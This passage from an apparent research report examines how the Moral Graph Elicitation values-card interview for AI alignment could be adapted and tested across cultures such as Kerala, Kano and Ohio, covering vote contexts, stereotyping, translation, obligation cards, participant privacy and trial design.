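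Researchers can save votes by testing a field across the whole graph before using it to split any arrow. If they varied the characters' ranks in the stories, 1,500 judgments would give 500 for each of three ranks, enough to detect a general difference of ten percentage points in approval but not to identify which arrows it affects. They could drop any field that made no difference in any of the populations.

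They can also let a narrow context borrow votes from a broad one. If $a$ of the $n$ voters in the narrow context approve an arrow, and a proportion $p$ approve it in the broad context, the estimate for the narrow context is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{a + m\,p}{n + m}$$

where $m$ is the number of votes that the broad result counts for. Say that 70% approve in general and $m$ is 10. If one of three voters approves in the case of an elder relative, the estimate is 62% and the arrow stays. If ten of 30 approve, it falls to 43% and the arrow goes. The drawback is that people in unusual circumstances get the common answer until enough of them have taken part.

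The evidence favours splitting votes by what the two people owe each other and by whether an outsider is harmed. Rank doesn't need a separate field if authority ranking is divided into deferring and being deferred to, which gives five kinds of obligation. Combining these with whether an outsider is harmed gives ten contexts instead of 24, and 5,000 participants would be enough. But Meera's uncle is both family and an elder, so someone would have to decide which counts for more.

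Researchers shouldn't split the votes by kinship or closeness, because both poorly predicted judgments in Earp and colleagues' study. The record can still include them as plain text, along with age and who will hear what is said. If a later trial shows that one of these details matters, researchers could then sort the old votes by it.

### Why culture should not be a field

Adding the user's culture to the context as well could stereotype people. If a developer wrote "When advising an Indian user about a relative", the context would assign Meera family duties before she had said anything about her family.

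The evidence supports the objection. Sixth Tone, an online magazine about China, describes a study by Peng and Liu that used a similar train-ticket dilemma. Concern for relationships was more likely to sway Chinese participants with more traditional views, so the label "Chinese" would poorly describe how any one of them would decide. The psychologist Elliot Turiel argues in *The Culture of Morality* (2002) that people scrutinise the practices of the culture they belong to, and that observers often mistake their complaints about unfairness for a lack of commitment to society.

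Recording relationships avoids much of this problem because it relies on facts about Meera's own life. Voters in Pune and Ohio could still disagree for cultural reasons, choosing different cards after reading the same record. Their votes can be labeled by population, but the label describes the voters, not Meera. If the voters disagree, a model could explain both considerations to Meera and ask which matters more to her, instead of guessing from her name.

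A relational field can still bring the stereotype back. A model that reads "uncle" next to an Indian name might fill in "owes him obedience". The obligation field should therefore contain only what the user has said or confirmed. If Meera says that her relatives expect her to keep quiet and that she thinks they are wrong, the record would have to keep their expectation separate from what she believes she owes.

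Even the relationship field can mislead in translation. Hindi has different words for a mother's brother, a father's younger brother and a father's elder brother, and in many families the three have different claims on a niece. If Meera writes in English, she will call each of them her uncle, and the model will have to ask which one she means, or at least how he is related to her.

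## Changing the interview and testing it in new populations

Nobody appears to have published a trial of MGE, or of values cards in any other form, outside the United States. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a global run, but no results seem to have come out of it. Any claim about how the interview would go in Kerala or Kano is therefore a prediction. Other projects have asked people in many countries about AI, though, and one of them used a chatbot to interview them.

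### AI interviews in many countries

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude website to talk to a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Anthropic had previously tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. The chatbot asked a fixed list of questions about people's hopes and worries and improvised follow-up questions. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

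One follow-up question resembles MGE's question about the good thing behind a rule. When people first mentioned productivity, the chatbot asked what it would make possible for them. Some who wanted to automate their emails turned out to want more time with their families, and an office worker in Colombia described cooking with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. So people in many countries will go from talking about a goal to talking about something they care about more when a chatbot asks. The chatbot didn't check whether they considered attending to that thing part of living well, which MGE would need to know. The participants were also all active Claude users, about 23,000 of them in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

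The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, uses group discussion instead. In its *Global Dialogues*, people recruited through Prolific spend 15 to 60 minutes on the platform Remesh, where they answer questions in their own words and then vote on one another's answers. The first pilot had 1,200 participants from 68 countries and ran in eight languages, according to the project's *2024 Annual Report*. Such discussions are possible even in countries at war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that the United Nations has run more than 60 of them on Remesh, including in Yemen, Iraq and Lebanon.

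*The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) compared the participants in seven rounds of Global Dialogues with the world's population and found an almost perfect match for gender and a good one for continents. For combinations of country, gender and age, however, about two thirds of the sample would have to be in different groups to match the world's population. The seventh round had 1,022 participants from 65 countries, an average of 16 per country, which is far too few to tell whether a method works in any of them.

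OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of several sensitive questions and explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished. But all participants had to be able to read English, so the survey excluded the people who most need translation.

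There is some evidence that chatbots are competent interviewers. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), researchers in Copenhagen randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small language model. The interviews took about equally long, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. However, the human interviewers were trained but not experts, and longer answers aren't necessarily more truthful. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites a less encouraging study from Japan, in which Sakaguchi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with people in clinical research. Agreement was above 80% for descriptive themes but only about 30% for themes to do with culture and emotion, which are mostly what a values card is about.

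### Rewriting the questions

Translating MGE's four questions into Malayalam, the language of Kerala, would not change the assumptions behind them. The table gives a short form of each question, its assumptions, and a possible alternative.

| Strategy | Present question | What it takes for granted | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | What do you pay attention to when you choose by this value? | People see what they did as a choice | What did the situation ask of you, and what did you keep an eye on while you did it? |
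| Underlying good | What good thing is this rule there to make possible? | Every rule serves some further good | Whom would you fail if you broke it? Would you still have to keep it if the good came about anyway? |
| Personal history | When did you live by this value, and what did you pay attention to then? | People have a story in which they acted on the value themselves | What would you be ashamed to neglect, and how would you notice that you were neglecting it? |
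| Role models | Whom do you admire for embodying this value, and what would they pay attention to? | People look for guidance to those they admire | What would an elder you respect notice here that you might miss? |

The alternative questions are biased too. A question about shame will bring up plenty of fear of gossip, so the chatbot should then ask whether the person would still be ashamed if nobody ever found out. The nurse from Kerala could say she would still be ashamed of leaving her father alone at night but not of missing a cousin's wedding, so only the first answer would be a good start for a card.

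The question about an elder works if people think of elders as perceptive. A man in Kano might reply that his uncle wouldn't notice anything special, because his uncle's job is to decide. He has understood the question, so the chatbot should ask what gives the uncle the right to decide and whether the man supports the arrangement. The interview also needs a way to record his answer.

In the interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full, the chatbot repeatedly tells the participant what she seems to value before asking its next question. Someone who thinks it rude to correct an interviewer will let a wrong summary stand, and the next question will build on it. It would be safer to ask participants to summarise their own values.

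The chatbot also asks whether the finished card is accurate, which encourages people to say yes out of politeness. It could instead show two cards, one with a deliberate mistake, and ask which is more accurate and what both leave out. People could then criticize the cards without seeming ungrateful, and anyone who chooses the one with the mistake probably isn't reading closely.

### A card for obligations

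An obligation card would give the man in Kano's answer a place. Here is how one might look for the nurse and for the Christian participant whose objections the chatbot set aside:

| Field | The nurse | The Christian participant |
|---|---|---|
| What I owe | Care while he is ill | Not to kill, before birth or after |
| To whom | My father | God |
| Why | He raised me | God commands it |
| Who else is bound | My brother, though perhaps only to send money | Everyone |
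| What I attend to | Needs he should be able to bring to his own child; promises I have made him | What the Bible says about the case; how others would feel |
| Who could release me | My father | The chatbot would have to ask |
| Do I stand behind it? | Yes | Yes |

Adding a line about duty to the existing card would be simpler, but it would cause a problem in the moral graph, where an arrow means that people can outgrow one value by learning another. People don't outgrow an obligation; they fulfill it, are released from it by the other person, or put something more urgent first. Arrows to and from obligation cards would need labels such as "takes priority over", and voters would have to answer a different question. But the card would keep a duty together with the attention it calls for, while Edelman and colleagues' separate models of norms and values would split them.

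The last field matters because people can describe a duty precisely and still think it unjust. If a woman writes "No, but my relatives expect it," a developer learns something useful about her situation but has no reason to count the duty among her values. Stoljar's objection is harder to meet, since a woman may sincerely answer yes because a demeaning norm has shaped how she thinks. No form can detect that in one person. But if hundreds of cards from one district describe daughters owing care and sons owing money, researchers can see the pattern and ask about it. Cards about closeness would hide it.

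A model trained on such cards might also start reminding users of their duties. Developers could limit this by having the model draw on an obligation card only after a user mentions that kind of obligation.

### Families, politeness and fear

Households make some decisions together, and no single member can fully explain them. Menkiti's view of the person is another reason to include other people in the interview. Researchers could interview a family together, but the most outspoken relative would then decide what goes on the card.

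It would be better to interview each member alone, then the family as a group, and then each member alone again to approve or reject the group's card. The nurse might say in private, but not in front of her aunts, that it is unfair that daughters come home and sons don't. Researchers should keep her private card and record that she rejected the family's card, without telling the family. They would also have to decide beforehand whether a family of 12 gets one vote in the graph or 12. One vote for each person who approved the card seems fairest.

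People may find a chatbot easier to confide in than a neighbour. Anthropic quotes a white-collar worker in Brazil who finds it easier to learn from AI because it doesn't judge, and an American student who told Claude things they couldn't tell their partner. Using a chatbot should therefore help with embarrassment, but not with the sometimes reasonable fear that someone else will read the conversation.

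The American trial sought participants who had had or considered an abortion. Doing the same in Nigeria, where abortion is a crime unless the woman's life is in danger, would create a list of people who may have admitted to a crime. In China or the United Arab Emirates, a local version of the Capitol riot scenario would ask people to type their views on political unrest into a system that stores them. Researchers should leave the abortion and unrest scenarios out in these countries, delete names and recordings early, and tell participants who can read which of their data.

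Researchers can also use a list experiment to estimate how many people held back. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I left something out today in case somebody reads it." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, so nobody admits to any particular one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people held something back. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China, published in 2019, and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. With 250 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the method would detect widespread fear but would miss fear among a small minority.

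### Translating a conversation

One standard way to check a survey translation is back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin popularised in 1970. One person translates the English questions, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates them back. Differences between the two English versions show where something went wrong. But a clumsy literal translation often comes back as the original wording, so the check misses the problem. For example, the German word *sinnvoll* would come back as "meaningful", even though Germans may take it to mean "sensible".

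Translation by committee deals with this better. Two or more translators work separately, then meet with a reviewer who knows the subject to debate each difference. Someone with the final say settles any remaining disagreements, and the team records the reasons. For MGE, the committee would need a member who understands the intended meaning of "constitutive", because translators who don't notice the distinction it makes can't preserve it.

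Neither method shows what participants understand. Researchers can learn this from trial runs called cognitive interviews, in which people answer a question and then explain in their own words what they thought it meant. An interviewer would have asked the Christian participant what she took "particularly meaningful" to mean, and the team could have changed the wording before the main study. Ten or 15 such interviews in each language, followed by a revision and another round, would catch the most common misunderstandings.

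MGE is also harder to review than an ordinary questionnaire, because the chatbot makes up most of its questions during the conversation and a committee can't approve them in advance. The committee can only approve the chatbot's instructions, then read a sample of real transcripts and mark each question that a native speaker would find odd, rude or leading. The team would have to repeat this review whenever it changed the language model, even if the instructions stayed the same.

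Starting without finished English questions would be better still. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* developed its questionnaire in stages across several countries. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), the researchers tested more than 100 statements on 840 people in the United States and India, then 90 statements in India, the United States and Iran, and then the surviving 71 in the United States, Ecuador and China. This gave them several chances to drop statements that worked only for Americans. However, they had written all the statements to fit six moral concerns, so a seventh was unlikely to emerge. A team revising MGE could avoid this problem by first collecting accounts of what people in Kochi and Kano attend to, then writing the questions.

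### When two cards become one

A good interview in every language could still produce a misleading graph, because the software merges cards that seem to express the same value. Suppose a woman in Wuhan submits a card called *xiao*, the Chinese word that English speakers usually translate as "filial piety". A translator who wants natural English might call it "caring for parents", and a card of that name already exists from Ohio:

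| Card from Wuhan, in translation | Card from Ohio |
|---|---|
| Whether my father is eating properly | Signs that Dad isn't eating well |
| Whether my manner makes him feel like a burden | Moments when he feels like a burden |
| Decisions I should put to him before I act | Chances to involve him in decisions |

Two of the three lines match, and the third nearly does, so the software could easily merge the cards, even if the translator had kept *xiao* as the title. The woman in Wuhan would then see only the card from Ohio, and with no other card to compare it with, she may well say it represents her. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped to raise the share of participants satisfied with such matches from 95% to 99%, but reaching 99% wouldn't show that the matches had become more accurate.

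The lost difference between the two women appears when each one's father opposes a job she wants in another city. The woman in Ohio tells her father about the job and listens to his worries, while the woman in Wuhan may think she can't accept it until her father agrees. Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford, two psychologists who work in Taiwan, proposed in 2003 that filial piety has a reciprocal side, based on gratitude and affection, and an authoritarian side, which puts parents' wishes first because of their position. The card from Ohio covers only the reciprocal side.

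Other projects have lost information about people's duties and beliefs by sorting or merging answers. Anthropic had Claude place each person's main hope in a single category. East Asia had the highest share of answers in "financial independence" (15%), a category about escaping economic constraints. The researchers read the answers and found that people there often connected money to filial piety. One Korean user needed it to look after their parents in retirement. Anyone who saw only the percentages would have missed this sense of obligation and assumed that these people wanted to be free of constraints.

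*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, with human review, to condense criteria that participants in OpenAI's survey had written or rated. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list had 13 criteria, including one about the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The short list has four. It keeps the advice to use simple analogies but omits the criterion about Islam, because another criterion asked for no religious commentary and the short list was meant to be free of conflicts. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that such lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Across all the prompts they tested, the short lists matched people's overall rankings of new answers as well as the full lists did (76% against 75%), so average accuracy did not reveal that anything was missing.

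Researchers could avoid most of this by merging cards only within a language and joining similar cards across languages with a link marked "related". For a closer check, they could give the Wuhan card to one group and the Ohio card to another, and have both groups advise on the same cases. If the groups differ about the job in another city, the cards fail Klingefjord and colleagues' standard, which requires that people following either card attend to exactly the same things. Merging only within a language would make the graph larger. If five countries each produced 85 cards, as the Americans did, there would be 425 cards to vote on.

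### A test in three places

A trial could separate the wording of the questions from the definition of a value by comparing three versions of the interview:

- **Translated:** the present interview, translated by committee.
- **Local questions:** questions written by a local team, leading to the same values card.
- **Local questions with obligations:** the same local questions, with the obligation card available as well.

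Researchers would randomly assign participants in Kerala, Kano and Ohio to versions of the interview. Ohio is essential because local versions that do better in Kerala might simply be better interviews. Only an Ohio team's attempt to improve on the original would show whether Americans gain as much. Researchers also need to describe the populations exactly. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on aligning language models with social expectations and found that many hardly defined whose expectations were involved. Researchers can sample "Hausa-speaking adults in Kano city, including those who can't read" by going door to door and letting people speak instead of type. A sample of "Nigerians on Prolific" would mostly be people already comfortable in English.

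Before the interview, each participant would describe the episode aloud without any questions from the chatbot. Local judges could then compare the card with an account that no version of the interview had influenced. A judge would read the account and four cards from the same version, one by this participant and three by neighbours who described similar events, and pick the participant's card. A judge who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The judge would then write down anything important that the card leaves out. Choosing among cards is safer than rating them from 1 to 5, since judges in Kano and Ohio may use a scale differently.

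In their study of story morals, Wu and Piper had three people make each comparison and mixed in morals that didn't fit the story, which can expose careless judges. Both practices would be useful here. The judges should speak the participant's language but live in another town, so that no one reads about their own relatives.

A month later, everyone would have a second interview about the same scenario. Half would get the same version as before and half a different one, and judges who don't know which would say whether the two cards express the same value. Some people will produce a new card because they thought of another episode, but that happens in both halves. Let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the share of matching cards among people who repeated a version and $r_{\text{switch}}$ the share among those who switched. Then

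$$\text{steering} = r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{switch}}$$

measures how far the interview itself determines the card. If the shares were 70% and 67% in Ohio but 70% and 40% in Kerala, the choice of questions would hardly affect Americans' cards and would often decide what Keralans appear to value.

The last measure is whether a card predicts what its author would do. After the second interview, participants would consider new cases, such as a sick father who tells his daughter to go back to her job abroad, and other people would predict their answers from the cards alone. Of the measures, this is the closest to what a developer needs, but it is demanding. In the study by Hitzig and colleagues, participants' criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two new answers only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

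The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. For 70% against 55%, that is about 160. Detecting that a gap is 15 points wider in Kerala than in Ohio takes roughly twice as many, or 320. Three versions in three places would then need 2,880 people, plus extra for those who don't come back. That is fewer than three rounds of Global Dialogues, but it would concentrate nearly 1,000 people in each place.

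Researchers should write down in advance what each pattern of results would mean:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The translated version does about as well in Kerala and Kano as in Ohio, and local questions add little | MGE is portable, and the worry about individualism was largely mistaken |
| The translated version does worse abroad, but local questions close the gap | The definition is portable and the present questions are not |
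| Only the version with obligation cards closes the gap | The definition leaves out part of what people in these places value |
| Obligation cards help just as much in Ohio | The definition is too narrow, but not because it is Western |
| No version closes the gap | The definition may be unsuitable, or the chatbot may interview badly in Malayalam or Hausa |

Resolving the ambiguity in the last row would require trained local interviewers to conduct some of the interviews in each place, using the same questions as the chatbot. If they got much better cards in Kano than the chatbot did, the problem would be the language model. If their cards were just as poor, better technology wouldn't help, and researchers would have good reason to doubt that MGE's idea of a value suits people in Kano.
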